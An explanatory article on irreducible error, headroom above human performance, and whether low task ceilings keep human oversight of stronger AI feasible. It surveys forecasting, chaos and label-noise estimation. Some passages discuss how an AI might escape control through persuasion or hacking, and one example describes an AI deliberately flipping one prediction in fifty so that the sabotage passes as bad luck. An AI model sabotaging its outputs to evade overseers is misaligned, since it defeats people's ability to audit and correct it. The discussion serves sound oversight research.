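# Irreducible task noise and where human oversight of stronger AI stays feasible

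## What do "irreducible error" and "room above human performance" mean?

Irreducible error is the part of a predictor's error that no gain in skill can remove. A doctor predicting which patients will return to hospital within a month makes some mistakes through inexperience, a bad rule of thumb or a lapse of attention. Other mistakes come from the task itself, because two patients with identical records can fare differently, and a doctor who has only the records must make the same prediction for both and be wrong about one. Irreducible error matters for AI safety because it limits how far any machine can outperform a skilled person at a given task. Some writers conclude that people could keep overseeing very capable AI on tasks where that limit is close to human performance.

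### The lowest error rate anyone can reach

For a question with two possible answers, let p be the true probability of "yes" given the predictor's inputs, meaning everything it is allowed to look at. The best policy is to answer "yes" when p is above one half and "no" when it is below. This policy is still wrong whenever the less likely outcome happens, which has probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of p and 1 − p. The average of min(p, 1 − p) over all the cases in the task is the irreducible error, also called the Bayes error. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, define it as the lowest expected error that any classifier could achieve, and they rely on the fact that this equals the average above.

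Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 10% chance of readmission and the other half a 40% chance. The most accurate rule predicts that no one will be readmitted. It is wrong for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 25% of all patients. No one with the same records could do better, so the ceiling, meaning the best possible performance, is 75% accuracy.

The Bayes error is zero if every p is 0 or 1, and it rises as the values of p get closer to 0.5. Ishida and colleagues say it tends to be low for natural images; one system misread only 0.21% of the handwritten digits in a standard test set. They contrast these with medical images, where even trained technologists can disagree about the right label.

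### The same split for probability forecasts

A "yes" can mean the forecaster thinks an event is 51% likely or 99% likely, so forecasters often state a probability instead. A common way to grade these forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

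The expected score splits neatly into two parts. Say the true probability is p and the forecaster says f. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − f)²; with probability 1 − p it fails to happen and the penalty is f². Weighting the two and collecting terms gives

expected Brier score = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's own error. The second is the floor, which remains even if f equals p exactly. For p = 0.7 the floor is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 80% can expect 0.22, and one who says 100% can expect 0.30. One who says 50% can expect 0.25, which is 0.04 worse than one who knows the exact probability.

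In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) works through the same expectation for medical researchers and warns them against comparing scores across datasets. Such comparisons can mislead because a forecaster who puts a 10% risk at 40% can expect a score of 0.18, which is better than the 0.21 a perfect forecaster can expect on a 70% event. In Hoessly's simulations with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, forecasts that matched every probability typically scored 0.167. Forecasts that strayed at random by up to 0.2 in either direction scored 0.179, so the floor of 0.167 made up almost all of their score. Outside a simulation, researchers can observe whether a patient came back but not that patient's true probability p, so they have to estimate the floor indirectly.

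### Headroom

Headroom is the distance between the performance of skilled people and the ceiling. Since no system's error can fall below the irreducible error, an AI's lead over people obeys a simple inequality:

human error − AI error ≤ human error − irreducible error.

If skilled people err 33% of the time and the irreducible error is 30%, no system can beat them by more than 3 percentage points, however intelligent it is. Three points may still matter a lot, since over 10,000 loan decisions they amount to 300 fewer mistakes. The inequality limits how much better than people an AI can be, but not how much worse.

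In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson describe two ways the room above human performance can be small. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a mind of unlimited ability could not do it very well.

Their main source of low ceilings is chaos, which makes small uncertainties in some physical systems grow exponentially over time. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, measuring today's atmosphere ten times more precisely adds a little over three days of useful forecast, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds about ten. Better instruments and models help, but each further day requires halving the initial error again. According to the essay, weather simulations have steadily improved at forecasting the first few days, but beyond about ten days they do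 worse than a guess from the local climate record. Some of the uncertainty starts at the scale of atoms, where no instrument can remove it.

Some readers of the essay objected that people also cope with weather by arranging things so that it matters less, as well as by predicting it. A system that cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next month might still design drains much better than any engineer. So a ceiling on performance applies to a particular task, and a low one in forecasting is weak evidence of how much a capable system could do by acting. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that many tasks leave ample room above human performance, and that a superintelligence might predict the statistics of a chaotic system better than people do even where it cannot predict the particular outcome.

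### Noise and headroom are different things

It is tempting to treat "noisy" and "little headroom" as the same property. They come apart in both directions.

Calling a fair coin toss is as noisy as a yes/no task can be. The irreducible error is 50%, which even a child can match, so there is no room above human performance. Chess has no noise. Every position has a fixed value under best play (a win for White, a win for Black or a draw), so the irreducible error in choosing a move that keeps that value is zero, and people are nowhere near it. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) looked at positions with at most six pieces on the board, for which computers have fully worked out the result of perfect play. It counted a move as a blunder if it threw away a forced win or a forced draw. The data covered 24.6 million such decisions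 by online amateurs and 880,000 from tournament games between the strongest players in the world, and even the best players blundered often enough to be worth studying. These are the simplest positions in chess, the ones textbooks drill. The gap is larger over the whole game. Stockfish, a free chess program, is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, according to its developers' announcement of version 18.

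People also do some noisy tasks worse than the noise requires. In a standard psychology task, participants repeatedly choose between two shapes, and chance alone decides which one pays, with one shape paying 70% of the time and the other 30%. Always picking the better shape wins 70% of rounds. Many adults instead pick each shape about as often as it pays, which wins only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022), adults played 240 rounds for money. On average, they picked the better shape about 70% of the time in the first quarter and more often later, but they didn't reach the point of always choosing it. Guinea baboons mostly settled on the better option in a matched version of the task.

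The irreducible error of that game is 30%, the same as in the example of people who err 33% of the time, but a player who matches the odds has 12 points of headroom where those people had 3. Gaining those 12 points doesn't take great intelligence. One likely explanation for matching the odds is that adults keep looking for a pattern in a random sequence, and participants who learn that the sequence is random come closer to the best strategy. Headroom therefore depends on which people one measures and what they know about the task, so one cannot infer it from a high irreducible error alone.

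### Irreducible given which inputs?

Machine learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the predictor's ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word, which means head. Irreducible error is the aleatoric part, and ignorance accounts for much of the room above human performance.

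However, the boundary moves when the predictor gets more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two groups that overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. In the earlier clinic example, suppose a new blood test divides the patients with a 40% risk into two equal halves, one with a 10% risk and one with a 70% risk. The best rule is now to predict "yes" for the 70% group, which is wrong for 30% of them. The test lowers the irreducible error for the whole clinic from 25% to 15% without any improvement in the predictor's skill.

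Even a coin flip is partly predictable. It obeys ordinary mechanics, and its apparent randomness comes from small differences in how the thumb launches the coin. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 flips by 48 people. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, but the coin landed on the side it had started from 50.8% of the time. For someone who sees the starting side, the irreducible error of calling a coin is therefore about 49.2%. Knowing who is flipping can help more. One participant's coins landed same side up in 60.1% of 2,800 flips, by far the most extreme rate in the group.

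"Irreducible" is always short for "irreducible given these inputs". For example, *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) defines the optimal forecast as the best one that can be computed from a stated set of inputs. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives the rule of thumb that more cases reduce epistemic uncertainty and more measurements per case reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Extra measurements can increase epistemic uncertainty for a while, because there is more to learn about how they relate to the outcome.

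*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows a gap in that rule with a small constructed example. All the available data come from one setting, where the outcomes are fair coin flips. The question concerns a second setting, where the outcome depends entirely on a hidden yes-or-no fact. A million more records from the first setting would not improve predictions about the second, but a single observation from the second would reveal the hidden fact. Young therefore distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: pure chance, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only data from somewhere else would remove. So when a predictor stops improving as its data grow, it may have reached the task's ceiling, or only the limit of what can be learned from that source of data.

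The same condition applies to the inequality for an AI's lead, which holds only if people and the AI work from the same inputs. Suppose the clinic's doctors do as well as the old records allow, erring on 25% of patients, and the AI gets the blood test as well. The doctors have no headroom by the old measure, but the AI can still beat them by 10 percentage points. People can also have the advantage, as when a nurse notices something at the bedside that never enters the file.

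### What counts as oversight

Human oversight of an AI means that a person or team (the overseer) judges the system's work and can correct it, with or without help from other AI tools. In case-by-case review, the overseer checks individual decisions and may overrule them, as when a loan officer reads each of a system's recommendations before the bank acts on it. In an audit, the overseer judges the system from its record over many decisions, for example by checking whether borrowers on last year's 10,000 approved loans repaid about as often as the system had forecast. The loan officer needs some ability to judge each applicant, while the auditor instead needs to know how a large enough number of loans turned out.

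## Why might a low ceiling make oversight easier?

A low ceiling on a task could make an AI easier to oversee because it limits how far the AI can pull ahead of the people supervising it. Several writers have defended parts of this argument since 2022. Put together, their claims run as follows:

1. Many important tasks have a low ceiling, because chance or chaos keeps anyone from predicting the outcomes well.
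2. On many of these tasks, skilled people with training and ordinary tools already perform close to the ceiling.
3. Even a far more capable AI can therefore beat them there only by a little.
4. To escape human control, an AI would have to be far better than people at some of these same tasks, such as long-range strategy and persuasion.
5. People can oversee a system that is not much better than they are at the tasks that matter.

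If people perform near the ceiling and both they and the AI work from the same inputs, it follows that the AI's lead must be small. The other claims are empirical, and each could be false.

### Forecasting and persuasion

The best-known version of the argument is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where machines far outperform people. In many other areas, they argue, irreducible error is high and human error is already close to it. Their examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at either than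 trained people, especially those working in teams with simple automated tools.

Persuasion matters for control because an AI that could talk its supervisors into anything would not need to break their safeguards. The condition about self-interest narrows the prediction considerably. In one set of tests, language models tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do unprompted. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that success at this would carry over to persuading someone to do something dangerous.

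They also admit they don't know how much slack to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or poor calibration (giving 80% to things that happen 70% of the time). Whether the prediction comes true could depend on this allowance. On the Brier score, a forecaster whose probabilities are always off by 10 percentage points does only 0.01 worse on average than one whose probabilities are exactly right, so whether a forecaster counts as "near the limit" depends partly on how large a gap one chooses to ignore.

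Narayanan repeated the claim in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He argued that no superintelligence will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, and that a surprising number of tasks have similar limits, with people "pretty much already at those limits". He did not estimate how many tasks this covers.

Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that control is "much more tractable" than people who worry about superintelligence suppose. They think that requiring a person to approve every decision either turns the reviewer into a rubber stamp or loses out to a cheaper and less safe competitor. They instead prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when a system departs from its expected behavior, and access rules that give a system only what its task requires.

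The forecasting claim compares AI with trained people using simple tools, but the conclusion about control compares it with people who have AI helping them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, objects that people defined this way can never fall behind, since every improvement in AI also counts as theirs. It points to chess, where teams of a person and a computer used to beat computers alone, until the person became useless around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the human disadvantage in chess to speed. Chess has no irreducible error, so the example can't refute a claim about noisy tasks, but it does show that good AI tools don't keep people level with AI where there is plenty of room to improve.

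### Where foresight stops paying

The fear that an AI might outmaneuver humanity is mostly a fear of its superior long-range strategy. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that superior intelligence helps least with this kind of strategy. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect the AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but an AI chief executive to have a small advantage at most.

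Barak and Edelman's central figure is a sketch, not plotted data, of how much skill a forecaster needs to predict an event about as well as anyone could, depending on how far ahead it is. At first, the required skill rises with the horizon. A glance out of the window is a decent guide to the next hour's weather, but a good five-day forecast takes a large computer simulation. Beyond some horizon, about ten days for weather, the best available forecast is a simple rule such as the seasonal average. Anyone can look that up, so extra skill no longer helps. They quote similar advice from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, to work on the questions between those a rule of thumb can answer and those nobody can.

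AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts part of this but corrects the figure. Finding the right simple rule can be hard. For example, a forecaster who knows that an El Niño is under way, and how it shifts rainfall, will beat one who has only the seasonal average. So the best possible forecast doesn't necessarily take less skill at long horizons, even though each extra unit of intelligence brings less benefit.

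Barak and Edelman cite cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations as evidence from human careers. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, members of parliament 0.7 and doctors 1.2, although the chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing decided success at the top, companies would recruit leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers, who are about three standard deviations above average. AI Impacts suggests instead that firms may give up some intelligence to get other useful traits, such as charisma. The scores also cover only the range found among people, so they are weak evidence about a machine far outside that range.

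The essay's contrast between an AI adviser and an AI chief executive is more useful for oversight. The adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will raise market share. A person can judge that reason and later check the result. The chief executive follows a strategy with no short justification, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through an enormous tree of moves and replies. People would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman think such strategies are much less useful outside chess, because chance events disrupt the expected sequence of moves and replies. If they are right, the plans worth following will mostly be ones an overseer can understand.

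A reader commented under the essay that an AI needs only one such strategy to work, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. They claim only that their view is more likely true than false. AI Impacts is also unconvinced that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. It concludes that the difference in skill may be smaller than one would expect, but that the argument does not show it is "close to zero".

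### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, worked through an example of how to prove that a ceiling exists for every possible intelligence. He wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In the example, a ball bounces between three round disks at the top of a pinball table. The table is flat and frictionless and the bounces lose no energy, so simple geometry determines the ball's path. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm.

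Take two possible paths that start out parallel, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike its surface at slightly different angles, which differ by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that difference, just as turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two. The paths therefore separate at an angle of at least 2d/R, and by the time they have crossed the gap they are at least this far apart:

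L × 2d/R = (2L/R) × d = 5d.

Every bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ meters, about the width of an atom, has grown to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ meters, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so of two possible paths, one could hit the next disk dead center while the other missed it. Measuring the ball's starting position more precisely wouldn't help, because quantum mechanics would then make its velocity less certain, so no intelligence can predict the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces.

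The example proves that a ceiling exists, but it doesn't show that people are near it. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter loses track of it at the fourth bounce. Atomic precision is a million times finer and adds only eight more bounces, but that still triples the length of the forecast. Heninger grants that a superintelligence with better cameras and more precise machining might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces.

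Critics of the chaos argument have made the same point in general terms. They reply that if chaos made planning futile, people could not plan either, yet people have built cities and flown to the Moon. The world must contain a good deal of order that a planner can use. The important question is how much of that order people have already found, which chaos theory doesn't determine. Chaos theory does count against one kind of story, which AI Impacts describes. In it, a confined AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, and this sets off a chain of events that ends with the AI controlling factories. Chaos would make some step in such a chain unpredictable to anyone.

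### Steering instead of predicting

Professional pinball players can score well without predicting 12 bounces. Heninger observes that they catch the ball on a flipper, then send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. This keeps the ball out of the chaotic part of the table, so they can keep scoring for a very long time. A low limit on predicting the ball therefore doesn't put a similarly low limit on the score. Several readers thought this refuted Heninger's broader claim that someone who can't predict a system can't plan to do consistently well in it.

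Feedback gives an agent another way around the limit. Suppose a machine could see the ball and re-aim it to within a tenth of a millimeter before every bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimeter by the next disk, where the machine would correct it. The machine could repeat this for a thousand bounces without forecasting more than one bounce ahead. Some controllers hardly forecast at all. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down topples at the slightest touch, but shaking its pivot up and down fast enough keeps it upright.

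Defenders of the argument can reply that steering takes continual access. AI Impacts notes that someone trying to control the weather would have to adjust the inputs every day to keep up with the growing uncertainty. An AI that had to keep intervening would give its overseers repeated chances to notice and cut it off, unlike one that needed only a single well-placed nudge.

That reply is weaker when the task is persuasion. AI Impacts argues that an AI couldn't accurately simulate a person to find out which words will work, because chaos in the brain can amplify small differences in under a second. But a persuader in conversation doesn't need the simulation, because it can watch the listener's reaction and adjust its next sentence. Frequent correction can make up for poor foresight, so a fast agent gains more from feedback than a slow one.

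The steering objection is weaker when the task is to make a forecast. A system that estimates the probability of an election result, and has no influence on the election, cannot improve its score by steering the outcome. The low-ceiling argument is therefore stronger for AI that only forecasts than for AI that acts on its forecasts.

### Speed, copies and diligence

Irreducible error limits how good a judgment can be, but not how quickly an AI makes it or how many copies of the AI work at once. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking an AI system for the chance that colds would become half as common by 2040. The system answered in five minutes for $8 and cited 212 sources. He estimates that a team of human superforecasters, people selected for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, would take weeks and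 charge tens of thousands of dollars.

Alexander argues that AI systems no more accurate than the best people can still earn much more on prediction markets, where traders bet on future events. A person may need several hours to find a market with mistaken odds and several more to decide how to bet, while an AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week. One developer told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi.

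If such a system makes 300 bets a week and each takes two hours to check carefully, checking them all takes 600 hours, or the full working week of 15 people. A single supervisor would fall far behind, even if they could forecast as well as the AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people are slow but think it seldom matters. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. Similarly, after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Safeguards like these can stop a fast system that is visibly going wrong, but they don't let a person judge its individual decisions. So for a fast system, an overseer's skill at the task matters less than the ability to audit the system's record and shut it down.

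### Small edges add up

A small lead adds up over many decisions, as with the 10,000 loans earlier. Suppose an AI wins 51% of its bets, gaining one stake with each win and losing one with each loss. Its average gain per bet is 0.51 − 0.49, or 0.02 stakes. Over n independent bets, its expected gain is 0.02n stakes. The standard deviation, which measures the typical effect of luck, is about the square root of n, so it grows more slowly than the expected gain.

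| Number of bets | Expected gain (stakes) | Standard deviation (stakes) | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 32 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 98% |

After 100 bets, hardly anyone could tell this AI from a coin-flipper. After 10,000 it is almost certain to have made money.

The edge in real forecasting could be larger. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a follow-up post from August 2026, Alexander used three loose analogies to guess how good the best possible AI could be. For events that go on to happen and that the market prices at 50%, the AI's forecasts would average between 54% and 62%. A well-calibrated forecaster with even the smaller advantage would win at least 54% of its bets against such a market, which is a bigger edge than the low ceiling may suggest.

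The arithmetic depends on the bets being independent and on someone continuing to offer even odds. Ten thousand bets on the same election amount to one large bet. Opponents also adapt. When Alexander asked the Kalshi developer whether the AI could multiply its money by as much again, the developer said no, because it had already taken most of the easy winnings and similar systems were now competing for the rest. A small edge in judging wars or elections would also have few chances to accumulate, because wars and elections are infrequent. The table fits trading and lending much better, since near-ties on individual decisions there can add up to a lopsided result over a year.

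### Being ahead somewhere else

An AI that only matches people at forecasting may be far better at other things, and it can use those skills against an overseer. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking and marketing. A supervisor might judge the risk of war as well as any AI and still lose control of one that can break into the computer that stores its forecasting record. Low ceilings would have to cover every skill an AI could use to escape oversight, and hacking does not seem to be a task where chance keeps performance levels similar.

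Barak and Edelman answer that people will have powerful tools too, such as AI systems with short-term goals that could help write provably secure software or monitor other AI systems. They add that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, so a strong system might justify its conclusions to a weaker checker. Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict what the AI can access.

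These defenses may well work. But a secure computer would be just as useful for containing an AI with plenty of room to improve, so this reply no longer relies on noise. In a 2026 note on automated AI research, Narayanan also makes a case for control that doesn't rest on a ceiling. He argues that people can stay in charge without joining in every task, as long as the overall process leaves enough points where they can step in. He thinks that arrangement could fail if AI systems come to design their own successors in a fully closed loop.

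### Near the ceiling, and near enough?

Two parts of the argument still need evidence, and the first is that people are near the ceiling. Alexander treats Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting as a test case. If AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, the prediction will look right, but if it keeps improving well past them, people were never near the limit. He expected a decisive answer within two years and, in the August post, gave about a 70% chance that AI would go far beyond the best people.

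Parity with people would not show that AI has reached a ceiling, because a system that will overtake them must match them first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports such a tie, although Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human scores in that comparison date from 2024.

A long plateau in human performance is also weak evidence that the remaining error is irreducible. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where people had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The plateau reflected the methods people had, and most of the remaining error was reducible.

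The argument also requires that being nearly as good as an AI be enough to oversee it. Suppose a doctor and an AI both predict readmissions with 25% error, the lowest rate the records allow at the clinic described earlier. The doctor can make each prediction independently, which is an advantage over supervising a system whose reasoning the doctor can't follow. But when the AI says a patient will stay well and the patient comes back, the doctor can't tell from that case whether the AI erred or the patient was unlucky. If the AI deliberately gave the opposite of its best prediction for one randomly chosen patient in every 50, its error rate would rise only from 25% to 26%, and most of the sabotaged predictions would look like ordinary bad luck.

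## How is the irreducible error of a task estimated?

Researchers can't observe the true probabilities behind real outcomes, so they estimate a task's irreducible error, or floor, from how people divide over the same item, how often near-identical cases turn out differently, or how a model's error levels off as it gets more data. Each method can overestimate or underestimate the floor. Overestimating it makes skilled people look closer to the limit than they are, which overstates the case for easy oversight, while underestimating it suggests room for improvement where there is none.

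### Averaging the doubt in each item

A soft label gives a probability instead of a plain yes or no. Ishida and colleagues take the soft label c for each item and average the smaller of c and 1 − c. Suppose a panel of doctors gives these probabilities of disease for five scans:

| Scan | Soft label, c | Smaller of c and 1 − c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
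| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last column averages 0.15, so the estimated irreducible error is 15%. More than half of it comes from the third scan.

The calculation doesn't use the scans, so a hospital could run it on its doctors' stated confidence without releasing patient records. It also doesn't require training a model. In simulations where the irreducible error was known, the estimate was fairly accurate with few items, while a neural network needed many more before its error came near that level.

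Five items are still far too few. If the soft labels are exactly right, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate from n items misses the true floor by no more than

√( ln(2/δ) / 8n ).

At 95% confidence, this is about 2 percentage points for 1,000 items and 0.7 for 10,000. For the five scans it is 30 points.

### Too few raters

Calculating the bound requires knowing the true probabilities. In practice, researchers usually ask several people to label each item and use the share who said "yes" as an estimate. With few raters, this method underestimates the irreducible error.

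Take an item that is a pure coin flip, so that each rater is equally likely to say "yes" or "no". Two raters will agree half the time, and the item then looks certain and contributes zero. The other half of the time they split, and it contributes 50%. The average is 25%, although the true figure is 50%. The same calculation for other panel sizes gives:

| Raters per item | Average estimate for a pure coin flip |
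|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 50 | 44% |
| 100 | 46% |

The underestimate is much smaller for clear items. If 90% of people would say "yes", two raters disagree 18% of the time, so the estimate averages 9% when the true error is 10%.

Ishida and colleagues give a correction that requires knowing which answer to each item is more likely. The researcher then counts the share of raters who chose the other answer, even when that share is more than half. For the coin flip, either answer can serve as the likelier one. If it is "yes", the share saying "no" among two raters is 0%, 50% or 100%, with chances of one quarter, one half and one quarter, so the average is the correct 50%. The correction works even with a single rater per item, although the margin of error doubles, to about 4 points for 1,000 items. However, a list of the likelier answer to every item is what the best possible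 predictor would produce. Few researchers have such a list, and anyone who did could estimate the irreducible error directly by checking how often the list was wrong.

*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that having too few raters always lowers the estimate on average, and it sets a much tighter limit on this bias than earlier work did. For 10,000 images with about 50 raters each, the earlier limit allowed a bias of 55.7 percentage points, which is useless because the irreducible error of a yes/no task can't exceed 50%. The new limit is under 0.3 points, but it assumes an irreducible error below 0.05%, which means that almost every image must be easy. For items whose two labels are almost equally likely, halving the bias takes about four times as many raters.

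Language datasets often have only a few labels per text, so the bias from small panels can change the conclusion. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studied GoEmotions, a collection of texts that about 3.4 raters each had labeled with one of 27 emotions or "neutral". With more than two possible answers, each item contributes one minus the share of its most common answer to the error floor. For emotions grouped into seven classes, the raw shares gave a floor of 25.8%, and an estimator that corrects for small panels gave 39.1%. Without that correction, treating some of the disagreement as careless labeling lowered the floor from 25.8% to 19.7%.

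The estimated irreducible share of one widely available classifier's error ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the estimator, so the same classifier can look far from the lowest achievable error or already at it. Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the error is irreducible, which holds under even the least favorable combination of methods.

The irreducible error also depends on what counts as the right answer, even when the comment being labeled is equally ambiguous. Suppose 70% of people would call a comment angry. A model that has to match one person drawn at random will be wrong at least 30% of the time. If it has to match the majority of three people drawn at random, the minimum is 21.6%, and for a very large panel it is close to zero.

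### Labels from a different source

Ishida and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, and CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labeled each CIFAR-10 test image. They turned the ten classes into yes/no tasks in four ways, for example by separating animals from artifacts. In all four tasks, a Vision Transformer (a type of neural network that processes images) had a lower error rate than the estimated irreducible error, which should have been impossible.

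They first suspected that the network had benefited from seeing the test images before, since the collection contains duplicates. The network's error rose slightly when they used a version without the duplicates and much more on a newly collected test set, but even there it stayed below the estimated floor.

The researchers concluded that the two sets of labels came from different versions of the photographs. CIFAR-10's creators searched the internet for words like "frog", shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and then asked people to remove mistakes. The CIFAR-10H raters saw only the shrunken pictures and had to pick one of ten classes. A picture from a search for "frog" could keep that label even if the small version was a green smudge, and the raters' doubts about such pictures raised the estimated floor. When the researchers instead scored the network against labels drawn from the CIFAR-10H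 raters, its error was at or slightly above the floor.

The network, like the raters, saw only the small pictures, so some of the raters' doubt came from the limits of their eyesight or effort rather than from a lack of information in the pixels. An error floor based on human doubt can therefore include errors that a better observer could avoid with the same input. This is a serious problem when the purpose is to estimate how far a machine could outperform people.

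Ushio and colleagues treat such soft labels as distorted and try to correct them using one label per item from the source that matters. They show that calibration, which adjusts the probabilities until events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, isn't enough on its own. In their example, anyone can perfectly tell apart two equally common groups, so the irreducible error is zero. Giving every item a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, because half the items are positive, but it produces an estimated irreducible error of 50%.

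Their preferred repair, isotonic calibration, keeps the order of the soft labels and replaces their values:

1. Sort the items from the lowest soft label to the highest.
2. Find the series of probabilities that never decreases along this order and fits the actual labels with the smallest squared error.
3. Average the smaller of each new probability and its complement, as before.

If four items in order have the labels no, yes, no, yes, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, because the middle two labels are out of order and are replaced by their average. The estimated floor is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 25%. A real application would need thousands of items.

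Isotonic calibration works if the raters rank the items correctly, even if all their probabilities are too close to 50% or too far from it. In simulations, the estimate was almost indistinguishable from the true irreducible error as long as fewer than about 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was far lower and more plausible than the one from the raw labels. The method can't recover information missing from the ranking, so if the raters give every item the same probability, it still returns a useless 50%.

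### Clothes and conference papers

Ishida and colleagues also collected Fashion-MNIST-H, a new set of labels for a standard test set of small gray pictures of clothing. The task was to separate tops, such as shirts and coats, from everything else. To avoid the mismatch they had found with CIFAR-10, they scored a neural network against labels drawn from the same raters who supplied the soft labels. Its error was 3.85% and the estimated floor was 3.48%, so about nine tenths of its error was irreducible by this measure. The gap was small even though they had chosen an ordinary network and made little effort to tune it. However, the floor applies to predicting what one of these raters would say about a 28-by-28-pixel picture, and the clothes would be easier to identify in the larger originals.

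Their third case was the decision to accept or reject papers at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Each reviewer gives a score and a confidence level. The researchers averaged the scores for each paper, giving more weight to confident reviewers, and fitted a curve that converts this average into a probability of acceptance. Over the seven years they studied, the estimated floor was lowest in 2017, at 6.8%, and highest in 2022, at 9.6%. In 2023 it was 8.0%.

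These figures assume that the person making the final decision chooses at random, with probabilities set by the reviewers' scores. Papers near the borderline contribute most of the estimated error floor, and those with very high or low scores contribute almost nothing. But the decision-maker may have good reasons for choosing one borderline paper over another, such as a flaw that only one reviewer noticed. A person or AI that read the full reviews could then predict decisions better than the estimated floor allows. The estimate is low partly because the decision-makers rely on the same scores. It doesn't measure whether a second set of reviewers would have scored the papers differently, which experiments with repeated peer review test directly.

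Ushio and colleagues extended the data to 32,829 submissions up to 2025. They describe the error floor as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. The data don't support that reading, because they include scores and decisions but not whether any paper was good.

### Comparing near-identical cases

Many datasets have only one label per item, such as the outcome of a loan or an operation, so there is no disagreement between raters to average. Similar cases can be used instead. The simplest method finds the most similar past case and copies its outcome. If the match is perfect, both cases have the same probability p of "yes", and the copied answer is wrong whenever the two outcomes differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at least the irreducible error, min(p, 1 − p), and at most twice that.

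Thomas Cover and Peter Hart turned this into limits on the irreducible error of a whole task in 1967. If R is the error rate of the copying rule on a yes/no task, then

R / (1 + √(1 − 2R)) ≤ irreducible error ≤ R.

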